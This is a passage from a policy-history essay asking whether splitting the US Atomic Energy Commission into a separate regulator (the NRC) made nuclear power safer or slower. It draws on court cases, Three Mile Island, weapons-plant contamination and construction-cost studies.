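Wessenauer's joke about fish referred to waste heat, a hazard that the AEC refused to regulate. A nuclear plant takes in water from a river, lake or sea to condense its steam and returns it warmer. Ten New England utilities planned to cool their Vermont Yankee plant this way, using the Connecticut River at Vernon, Vermont. Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts offered evidence that the warm water would reduce the river's oxygen, encourage algae and stop salmon and other fish from reaching their spawning grounds. The AEC's licensing board ruled that the issue was outside its jurisdiction. On the last day of the hearing the company said it would add cooling towers, and the AEC checked the plans for them only for their effect on radiation safety.

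New Hampshire appealed, and a federal appeals court ruled for the AEC in January 1969. Judge Coffin (1969), in *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, found that Congress had only radiation in mind when it told the AEC to protect public health and safety. The Joint Committee knew how the AEC read the law and had not objected, and the Supreme Court had treated similar silence from the committee as approval in the Fermi case. Congress was already considering bills to widen the AEC's powers, and Coffin thought the decision should be left to Congress. He reached this result "with regret", because he saw a "serious gap between the dangers of modern technology and the protections afforded by law".

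Other agencies could not easily control the pollution that the AEC left unregulated. According to Sports Illustrated's *The Nukes Are in Hot Water* (1969), the federal water pollution agency could do nothing until a company had built a plant, damaged the water and provoked a protest. The agency wanted the AEC to deal with heat during licensing, when a company could still change the design cheaply, but the AEC refused. A U.S. Senate committee reported that the AEC's rules barred testimony about any pollution except radioactive discharges, and that state pollution agencies doubted that they had the power to impose controls on nuclear plants.

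The dual mandate is at most part of the explanation. Under Coffin's ruling, the AEC had read the law correctly, and a regulator with no promotional duties would have had the same limited powers. Yet Walker finds that the AEC resisted regulating heat because it feared that the cost of cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive with other fuels. The two explanations can both be true, since an agency that dislikes a new duty will readily conclude that it lacks the legal authority to take it on.

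The dispute also shows a weakness in organising regulation around a technology, which is that nobody may be responsible for all the harm the technology can do. The AEC had authority over nearly everything to do with civilian nuclear power, but the only hazard it covered was radiation. Agencies responsible for rivers and fish covered the waste heat, but they became involved too late to change a plant's design.

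### Calvert Cliffs

Congress closed much of the gap with the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970. It required every federal agency to study and document the environmental effects of its major actions and to consider alternatives. The AEC took eleven months to adopt rules for carrying this out. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules in court. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit struck them down in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971).

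They objected to four of the rules. Licensing boards could ignore a plant's environmental effects unless somebody at the hearing raised them. Nobody could raise effects other than radiation at any hearing that the AEC had announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect. If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for water quality for example, the board had to accept this and could not examine the issue further. And if a company already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changes to the plant until the company applied to run it, by which time the plant would be nearly complete.

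The judges called the AEC's reading of the first point "crabbed" and said it made "a mockery of the Act". They thought it unrealistic to expect that a member of the public would always come forward with the knowledge, energy and money to challenge the staff. On the second point, the AEC said it needed an orderly transition and that the country was short of electricity. The judges answered that an orderly transition should still move faster than "a funeral procession".

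The judges' answer on the third point matters most for the question of scope. An agency that certifies water quality checks only whether pollution stays below a limit, not whether the plant's benefits are worth the remaining damage or whether a cheap design change would prevent it. The judges held that only the agency responsible for the whole project could weigh all of this together, which is a good argument for a regulator with a wide view of a technology. It also partly answers Jack Devanney's complaint that a pure regulator never has to count the benefits of nuclear power. The environmental law required the AEC to count them, and an agency can do this without a duty to promote the industry.

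The AEC had to rewrite its environmental rules, which in effect stopped it from licensing plants for a time. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) noted that the agency now had to assess a broad range of ordinary environmental effects for every plant that needed a permit or a licence. The AEC had tried to avoid delay but caused a much longer one. It announced in August that it would not appeal the ruling.

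### Testing Walker's verdict

Walker thinks the industry and its critics were each partly right about the AEC. It often overruled companies, even when this added to the cost of nuclear power, and he rejects the idea that it worked in "meek and heedless complicity" with them. But its dual mandate "predisposed it to treat industry concerns sympathetically". He traces the AEC's faith in nuclear power to its duty to promote the technology, the views of its leaders, pressure from the Joint Committee, and years of experience and study. He does not estimate how much each contributed, which matters for anyone designing an agency because Congress could remove only the duty to promote by splitting the AEC.

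Staffing is the easiest of the other explanations to test. The AEC's regulators were few and overworked, which helps to explain slow reviews and late rules. It does not explain what happened to the WASH-740 update, because Brookhaven had already drafted its part and Beck had written the section on probability. Nor does it explain why Pesonen was told that no report existed, since that required no extra staff.

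Pressure from the Joint Committee explains more, but it was not always in the same direction. In the Fermi case, the committee's leading members attacked the AEC for being too lenient. Holifield asked for the WASH-740 update, although he also approved the letter that left out its figures. The committee did want reactors quickly, and commissioners who depended on it for their budget knew this.

Shared belief in nuclear power is the hardest explanation to separate from the mandate, because people who thought reactors dangerous seldom made careers at the AEC. Comparing officials who shared that belief but had different jobs helps separate the two. The regulatory staff kept reactors out of cities, while the commissioners, who also had to promote nuclear power, refused to make the rule official. Beck, a regulator, wanted to publish at least a summary of the accident study, but the division that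 developed reactors objected. This suggests that officials' duties affected their judgment, whatever they believed about the technology. The evidence is imperfect because the commissioners and the development division were also under more pressure from Congress and the industry than the regulators were.

Radon allows a similar comparison between agencies. The Public Health Service, which had no reactors to fuel, drew attention to the miners' deaths, while the AEC worried about the mines. Each agency gave most weight to the consequences it would have to answer for, though the comparison cannot show which had the balance right.

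The most direct evidence is what officials said privately at the time. Vance told his fellow commissioners that delaying the Fermi permit might hold back an important programme. Szawlewicz argued against publishing worst-case figures because opponents would use them against new reactors. Both men treated the industry's growth as a reason for a decision about safety or disclosure. An independent regulator who believed in nuclear power might have thought the same, but he could not have claimed that promoting it was part of his job.

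There is also evidence that the mandate left the AEC's leaders a good deal of choice. James Schlesinger became chairman in August 1971, a few weeks after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and one AEC official compared him to "General Patton assuming command of a beaten army". In October Harold Price resigned as Director of Regulation at Schlesinger's request. That month Schlesinger told a meeting of nuclear companies that the AEC had always "fostered and protected" their industry, and that this had been right at the time, but that they should no longer expect it to fight their battles. He said the AEC would act as a referee for the public and carry out the court's ruling in full.

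Between July and October, a new chairman, a lost lawsuit and angry critics changed the AEC's environmental policy, but its dual mandate and structure stayed the same. Nothing in the law would have stopped the next chairman from reversing the policy.

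## Whether separation made nuclear technology safer

Under the AEC, a new chairman could always have gone back to defending the nuclear industry. After January 1975, that was not part of the NRC's job. But the weapons plants stayed under an agency that both ran them and judged their safety, first ERDA and then the Department of Energy.

The 1974 breakup allows a rough comparison because it gave civilian reactors a separate regulator but left the weapons plants without one. If separating promotion from regulation makes a technology safer, safety should have improved more at civilian reactors after 1975 than at the weapons plants.

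### The NRC's first four years

The first serious accident came nine weeks after the NRC opened. On 22 March 1975, a technician at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, was using a lit candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cables when the flame set fire to the insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and, according to the NRC, nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected.

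The AEC had relied on redundancy, which means installing more than one of each safety system so that a single failure does no harm. At Browns Ferry the cables for several systems ran so close together that one fire could damage them all, which engineers call a common-mode failure. According to the NRC, the AEC's design rules had not dealt with this adequately. The AEC had also licensed both reactors, so the fire is better evidence about the AEC's regulation than the NRC's. The NRC is responsible for what followed, and it did not issue detailed fire rules until 1980.

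The NRC also inherited an unfinished study of reactor accidents. In 1972 the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a severe accident was. The AEC had tried to answer the same question in 1965 but had too little operating experience to do so. Rasmussen's team got around this by using fault trees. They started from a bad outcome, such as no water reaching the core, and worked backwards through every combination of broken pumps, stuck valves, lost power and human mistakes that they thought could cause it. Then they combined the failure rates of the parts, which engineers could measure because pumps and valves, unlike whole reactors, fail often enough.

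The NRC published the final report in October 1975. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes. Some critics thought the team had missed many of the ways an accident could develop. Others complained that the data did not support the comparisons in the executive summary, which was the part most people read. Representative Morris Udall pressed for an outside review, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the method but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

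The AEC had told a member of the public that no report of its own accident study existed. The NRC published criticism of a study that favoured the industry, then partly disowned the study. This contrast is the best early evidence that the split changed how the regulators behaved. But the new agency does not deserve all the credit, because Congress had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and Udall chaired one of the committees that took over its work. Under the old arrangement, he would have had much less power to ask for a review.

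Lewis's group also recommended that the NRC use Rasmussen's methods to study real mishaps and find out whether his team had left out any kinds of accident. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) recounts that the NRC began doing this in 1979. By then, the much worse accident at Three Mile Island had happened.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months. Its owners opened it on the last day of 1978, and according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, they would have lost a $40 million federal tax break by waiting another day.

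On 28 March 1979 a pressure relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the core. The control room instruments did not clearly show the leak, and the operators did not realise they were losing coolant. The emergency core cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle. By the time experts understood the problem and flooded the core, about half of it had melted.

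The Three Mile Island accident supported neither side in the long dispute over emergency cooling. The AEC and its critics had argued mostly about whether water would reach the fuel after a sudden break in the largest pipe. At Three Mile Island, a small valve failed, and the emergency cooling equipment worked but operators turned it down. Rasmussen's team had already found that small leaks and operating mistakes contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks, but neither the NRC nor the industry had changed its priorities to match.

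The containment building at Three Mile Island held. According to the NRC, less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be traced to the accident. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union left three times as much iodine around the plant as the accident had.

The public could not have known this at the time. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might burn or explode, and newspapers warned of an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The NRC then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn.

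The most damaging discovery was that the same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. The NRC knew about the incident, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. This failure is hard to blame on any wish to promote nuclear power. The NRC had inherited an organisation built to review designs before a plant opened, and had no office responsible for studying what went wrong at plants afterwards.

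### What the Kemeny Commission found

John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the twelve-member commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its October 1979 report, *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, strongly criticized the NRC. According to the report, a serving NRC commissioner still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

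The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made overall safety its first priority. For example, once the staff had labeled a safety problem "generic," meaning that it affected several plants, they could finish licensing an individual plant without solving it.

The evidence of promotional habits at the NRC is partly one commissioner's opinion, but he was well placed to judge, and the agency's treatment of generic problems supports him. Most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and the licensing work itself probably encouraged these habits too. Companies with billions of dollars invested in unfinished plants wanted decisions, and the staff could measure their progress by the number of applications they completed. An agency in that position may lean towards approval even if its legal duty is only to protect the public.

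Kemeny and his colleagues wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. In 1980, Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority, especially in emergencies. Investigators who thought that separation had not yet worked recommended changing the regulator's leadership and attitudes rather than reuniting it with the people who developed reactors.

### The civilian record after the accident

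The NRC changed more in the two years after Three Mile Island than in the four years before it. Peter Bradford, a commissioner at the time, told The Nation that the accident divided regulation into a before and an after. The agency tightened the rules for training, testing and licensing operators, and made companies reassess their control rooms. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. A new office reviewed reports of mishaps from all the plants, and such a review might have caught the warning from Davis-Besse. The agency also studied how small leaks and equipment faults could grow into serious accidents, and paid for more research on damaged fuel and hydrogen.

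The industry also began to police itself, because executives had learned that one company's accident could ruin them all. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect members' plants and grades them in private. When the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute's criticism of the plant owner's management helped push out the company's top executives.

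This supports what AEC officials had always believed, that people who want nuclear power to succeed have a strong reason to prevent accidents. But plant owners acted on that reason only after an accident frightened them, and at a time when an independent regulator could close their plants.

According to the industry's own figures, the typical American reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times a year in 1980 and little more than once a year in 1990. No American power reactor's core has melted, even partly, since 1979.

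The NRC's count of "precursors", events or faults that noticeably raise the chance of core damage, is a better measure of how close reactors have come to an accident. A fault, such as a broken emergency generator, counts if it added at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage over the time it lasted. An event, such as a sudden loss of outside power, counts if its calculated chance of leading to core damage, given the state of the plant, was at least one in a million or the plant's chance of core damage after an unrecoverable loss of its normal cooling, whichever is higher.

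Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 accident precursors from 2015 to 2024, or about one for every thirteen years of reactor operation. This was the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Researchers at Oak Ridge had counted 169 between 1969 and 1979, when far fewer reactors were running, or about two for every five years of reactor operation. The fivefold fall is only a rough indication because the researchers chose events differently in the two studies. The earlier period also includes years before and after the AEC's breakup, so it can't be used to compare the AEC with the NRC.

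The recent figures are less reassuring in detail. Most of the 74 precursors were minor, but two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 per cent of the decade's total risk. Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate within the decade, so most of the improvement came earlier. The last three years included 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total on record, from 1990 to 1992.

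The count also depends on the NRC's thresholds. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana carried a six-in-a-million chance of core damage, but the NRC did not count it because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million.

The NRC is also evaluating its own work to some extent. Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that the agency's oversight remains effective. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors it rated for 2025 in its highest performance category and the other five in the second, so the ratings do not help much in telling one plant from another.

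The last precursor serious enough for a special report to Congress, with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage, was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC had suspected cracks in plants of that type and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the company wait until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. Critics had found much the same fault in the AEC, which the regulators had left 27 years earlier.

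### Three weapons plants

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. Its plants released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it before 1948, while the Three Mile Island accident released less than 20. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released several thousand curies to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They stored liquid waste in underground tanks, 67 of which leaked or probably leaked. In 1973 one tank lost about 115,000 gallons over several weeks before anyone acted. Nearby residents learned the extent of the early releases only in 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of old records.

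Hanford's record mainly counts against the Manhattan Project and the AEC. The Fernald plant near Cincinnati, Ohio, which made uranium metal for plutonium-producing reactors, is better evidence about the years after the split. In 1984 residents learned that the plant had been releasing uranium dust into the air and that nearby wells were contaminated. The Department of Energy had known about the wells since 1981. Residents sued the contractor, and the government settled for $78 million in 1989. In court papers, government lawyers acknowledged that officials had known about the releases while the plant was running.

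Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Fires in 1957 and 1969 burned plutonium there, and after the second one an outside chemist, Edward Martell, found plutonium in the soil beyond the fence. Like the Fernald neighbours, people near Rocky Flats depended on outsiders to find out what the plant had released. Conditions remained poor under the Department of Energy. On 6 June 1989 dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences involving hazardous waste and water pollution and paid $18.5 million, and the plant never made weapon parts again.

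The raid was possible because other laws had begun to apply to the weapons plants. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the general hazardous waste law covered a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy claimed an exemption under the Atomic Energy Act. State agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency could then inspect the sites for chemical waste, but they still had little authority over radiation. The outsiders who finally prosecuted Rockwell therefore worked for agencies that dealt with pollution and crime and had no particular responsibility for nuclear technology.

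Outsiders had also stopped at least one of the AEC's mistakes. In 1970 it announced plans to bury highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without a thorough study of the rock and groundwater. The state geologist doubted that the site was suitable. The AEC dropped the plan in 1972, and the NRC acknowledges that the concerns of its opponents "proved to be well founded".

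### Outside oversight that stopped short of regulation

In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency of up to five members that examines safety at the weapons plants. The existing system had become hard to defend after Chernobyl, which drew attention to a Hanford reactor that, like Chernobyl's, lacked a full containment building, and after reports of unpublicised accidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina. The board began work in late 1989, a few months after the Rocky Flats raid.

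The board can inspect plants, demand documents and recommend changes. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons. Unlike the NRC, the board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order a shutdown, so it depends on the department's cooperation. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the board's access to information, and Congress strengthened the board's rights the following year.

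In 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary set up an advisory committee, co-chaired by former NRC chairman John Ahearne. It recommended that outside agencies regulate safety at nearly all the department's nuclear sites. O'Leary endorsed the idea in 1996 and proposed to give the job to the NRC over ten years. This would have extended the 1974 split to the part of the AEC that Congress had left intact.

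The department instead began with pilot projects, in which NRC staff worked out what regulating a few sites would involve. They thought it was feasible and would not cost much. The sites included a research laboratory in California and a storage pool for used fuel in South Carolina, but no working weapons plants. The safety board argued in 1998 that the change would not be worth the cost and disruption, though it had an interest in the outcome because the NRC might have replaced it. O'Leary's successors were less keen than she was, and in 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson decided not to ask Congress for the necessary law.

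By then the worst plants had closed, so there was less to gain from a new regulator. There was also little public pressure. The NRC's main reforms had followed an accident that millions watched on television, but contamination at the weapons sites had built up slowly, and most people had never heard of the proposal to regulate the sites.

### The bill for the weapons sites

In the early 2020s, the Department of Energy reported an environmental liability, the expected cost of future cleanup, of a little over $500 billion, mostly for sites contaminated by weapons production and nuclear research. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) gives the cost only as "hundreds of billions of dollars" and adds that many of the buildings the work depends on are 50 to 70 years old and well past their design life.

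The figure is still uncertain because nobody knows how the department will treat some of the waste. The GAO estimates that mixing Hanford's remaining low-activity waste with a cement-like grout, instead of turning it into glass, could save up to $210 billion. The GAO also found that the department could not readily state the scope, schedule or cost of cleaning up soil and old landfills. *DOE can’t pin down costs, schedules for nuclear cleanups* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that this work might cost $15 billion over 60 years at just eight sites. By March 2026, the costs of the department's large cleanup construction projects had risen more than $2 billion above earlier estimates, according to *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (Nuclear News, 2026).

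The whole sum cannot fairly be blamed on letting an agency judge itself after 1975, because much of the contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Managers who wanted to clean it up in 1975 would still have inherited most of it. The liability is better evidence that the AEC postponed costs while nobody outside the agency could make it account for them.

### What the comparison can and cannot support

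The civilian reactors improved, while the weapons plants did badly enough to end in a criminal prosecution. This fits the case for separation, but the two groups had always differed in ways that could also explain the gap. The government built the oldest weapons plants in a hurry during a war, using processes that nobody had run on a large scale. The weapons plants handled plutonium in forms that power companies never touched. Secrecy kept neighbours from asking questions, and the government continued to demand warheads through the Cold War. A power company that polluted a river risked lawsuits and angry customers, while the government usually protected its weapons contractors from the cost of accidents.

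The safety records of reactors and weapons plants are also hard to compare, because analysts judge reactors by their chance of a core accident, whereas the evidence against the weapons plants is mostly about waste and routine releases. Some of the 1980s scandals concerned things the AEC had done decades earlier, so their timing partly reflects when people found out.

The greatest weakness of this comparison is that the weapons plants never had the AEC's internal separation. Before 1975 the AEC's reactor regulators had their own director, outside advisers and public hearings, and the weapons plants had none of these. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of having a regulator against having none, and is weaker evidence on whether an independent regulator is better than a separate staff under the same commissioners. The best evidence on that question is still the reactor regulators'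 conduct before and after the split, which changed only modestly until 1979.

The naval reactors programme shows that an organisation that regulates itself can build reactors and run them safely for decades. The programme, which designed the Navy's reactors under Admiral Hyman Rickover, moved from the AEC to ERDA and then to the Department of Energy, and it still both develops reactors and sets their safety rules. The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident on any of its ships. The programme has contaminated sites to clean up, a liability that the GAO put at $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025. Rickover led the programme for more than thirty years, controlled the training of every officer who ran a reactor, and did not have to compete for customers. Few agencies could copy those conditions, and the AEC's civilian programme did not.

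Given those limits, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the Senate committee made in 1974. Outside authority over safety seems to matter a great deal. The Department of Energy knew about the contaminated wells at Fernald for three years before the neighbours did, and serious enforcement at Rocky Flats came from agencies that did not need the plant's output. At civilian plants, inspectors who could close a reactor made the industry's self-policing more credible. Separation also gave the NRC its own research managers and commissioners whose only job was regulation, which must have made the reforms after Three Mile Island easier to carry out.

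Separation did not by itself change how the regulators worked. For four years they kept much of the AEC's outlook, and they missed a warning that could have prevented the country's worst reactor accident, at Three Mile Island. The measurable gains came during the 1980s, five to fifteen years after the split, when the accident, new training rules and the industry's institute were also having an effect. Nobody can say how much the NRC would have improved without the accident, or how much the AEC would have improved after it. The AEC would surely have trained its operators better too, but it is much more doubtful that it would have kept closing plants for poor management while trying to persuade utilities to order more.

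## Whether separation slowed nuclear power

An agency that can close a badly run plant can also stop a good one from opening, and Devanney and Adams think the NRC has often done so. They argue that an agency that gains nothing when a company finishes a reactor has little reason to reject a new safety requirement, so the rules multiplied, plants took longer to build and cost more, and utilities stopped ordering them.

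President Trump made the same charge in a May 2025 executive order on the NRC. He noted that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that only two reactors authorised since then had entered service. The contrast is real, but the NRC opened in January 1975, so its first four years fall in the period that Trump treats as the successful one.

### Orders and cancellations

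The yearly figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a federal collection of energy statistics.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
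| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 224 reactors in the ten years to 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none for the rest of the century.

The slump began while the AEC was still in charge. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, the AEC reported that utilities had put off about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. The AEC blamed the utilities' worsening finances and lower forecasts of electricity demand. The industry had welcomed the reorganisation, which Congress passed that October, so fear of the new regulator probably doesn't explain the delays.

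The NRC kept issuing construction permits. It and the AEC together issued 46 from 1975 to 1978, nearly all of them after the NRC took over, compared with 49 in the previous four years. Permits stopped only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors. The number of full-power operating licences issued did fall, however, from 38 in 1971–1974 to 17 in 1975–1978. A slower regulator could explain the fall, but so could the delays that utilities chose themselves.

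### Demand and money

From 1960 to 1972 American electricity use grew by 7.1 per cent a year, fast enough to double every ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6 per cent a year, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities had planned their plants by extending the old trend. By 1982 their planned capacity was about 33 per cent above peak demand, up from 21 per cent in 1973, even after the plant cancellations.

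Borrowing had also become more expensive, which hurts nuclear power more than its rivals because most of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it earns anything. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk 1978) reports that the yield on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5 per cent in 1967 to 8.4 per cent in 1976. Over the same period, the time from applying for a permit to opening a plant grew from five years to nine. A dollar borrowed at the start of a project would have grown to a debt of $1.31 after five years at the 1967 rate, and $2.07 after nine years at the 1976 rate.

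Many utilities could no longer raise the money to build reactors. In 1970 almost 80 per cent of them had one of the top two credit ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. Some state regulators also refused to let them raise prices. In March 1973 a Georgia utility put off two reactors after regulators rejected its request for a rate increase.

Slow growth in demand also explains most of the gap between what the Senate Committee on Government Operations expected in 1974 and what utilities built. The committee cited projections that the number of reactors in the country would grow from 43 to 1,000 by 2000, and their share of its electricity from 6 to 60 per cent. In 2000 the country had 104 reactors, which supplied about 20 per cent.

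The projection assumed plants of about 1,000 megawatts each. A thousand such plants would have generated about 4.9 trillion kilowatt-hours a year even at 56 per cent of their maximum output, the rate American reactors achieved in 1975. The whole country generated about 3.8 trillion from all sources in 2000, so there would not have been enough demand for that many reactors, however friendly the regulator.

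Demand is only part of the explanation. Between 1972 and 1983, utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear plants as coal plants. After inflation, nuclear plants planned for the 1980s cost over five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 per cent less time to build. Critics who blame separation for the extra cost of nuclear power have to show that the NRC's independence caused it.

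### How much of the rise began under the AEC

The reactors of the 1960s looked cheaper than they were. Between 1962 and 1966, General Electric, Westinghouse and smaller manufacturers sold thirteen plants on "turnkey" contracts, under which the manufacturer built the whole plant for a fixed price. Oyster Creek in New Jersey cost its owner $91 million, but the AEC later estimated that it cost General Electric $170 million. Montgomery and Quirk's educated guess is that General Electric and Westinghouse together lost about $1 billion. Devanney's case for the AEC relies on the cheap electricity from plants of this period, but the manufacturers had paid part of the cost of building some of them.

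Prices rose quickly once the manufacturers stopped taking the losses. Utilities expected plants they ordered in 1966 to cost about $125 per kilowatt of capacity, but those finished by January 1977 cost about $240. Plants ordered in 1968 cost about three times the original estimate. By January 1975, when the NRC opened, utilities estimated that reactors ordered in 1973 would end up costing $583 per kilowatt. These figures include inflation, so they exaggerate the rise. Some of the finished plants opened during the NRC's first two years, but utilities had done most of the building under the AEC.

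The AEC itself attributed part of the rise in nuclear plant costs to regulation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a 1968 AEC study that found nuclear plants had become 15 to 20 per cent more expensive in a single year. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of the increase. Another cause, according to the AEC, was the "evolutionary interpretation of safety requirements", meaning that its staff kept asking for more. IFP, a Washington think tank, also traces the growth of regulatory requirements to the late 1960s and early 1970s.

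Licensing slowed too. Companies that applied for a construction permit in 1966 waited 10.5 months on average, while those that applied in 1970 waited almost 38. Opponents who contested permits caused only part of the delay, because the average wait for an uncontested permit also rose, from about 9 months to 28. The AEC's staff had too many applications, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 then made the agency assess each plant's effect on the environment. By October 1972 the trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that 48 plants had been delayed since that ruling.

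Montgomery and Quirk tried to separate these causes. Plants that opened in 1976 cost 136 per cent more per kilowatt than those that opened in 1972. Construction prices and interest rates alone would have raised costs by about 60 per cent. They attribute the rest to new safety and environmental requirements, longer projects, and shortages of labour and equipment. They think the shortages mattered most before 1970, and changes resulting from licence challenges mattered most afterwards. The utilities had construction permits for these plants before the NRC existed, so the rise cannot be blamed on a regulator reluctant to approve them.

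### What happened to costs under the NRC

Costs also rose steeply under the NRC. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected figures for 349 reactors in several countries. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports the study's finding that American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long. Companies had to redesign and rebuild parts of plants already under way.

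The comparison leaves out interest, which Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticise as an error. When judging the regulator, this omission probably understates the cost of delay, since a company pays interest for every extra year. With or without interest, changing rules during construction was very expensive. But the AEC had also changed its rules for emergency cooling while companies were building plants, and any regulator would have been under pressure to change rules after a partial core meltdown that was covered live on television.

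In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 61 categories of cost for one standard type of Westinghouse plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A federal database listed several causes, including new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

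Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to measure how safety regulation affected the cost of the containment building. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. This probably understates the full effect of regulation, because some design changes in their other categories also had safety purposes. The estimate also covers only the containment building, which accounted for 3 or 4 per cent of the plant's direct cost.

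Some of the waste had causes other than regulation. In a survey of workers at six nuclear sites, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 per cent of unproductive time. Much later, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the abandoned VC Summer plant in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Vogtle project had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

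The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation and criticizes many supporters of nuclear power for now playing down its effect on costs. The institute is right that regulation raised costs substantially, but the AEC had been adding expensive rules for years before 1975. Separation may have made later rules stricter, but the cost studies cannot show by how much because nobody knows what the AEC would have done after Three Mile Island.

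### France and Japan

France and Japan offer another way to examine whether separation slowed nuclear power, because each built most of its reactors while its regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. France committed to a large nuclear programme in 1974 and ordered most of its eventual fleet of 58 reactors within about a decade.

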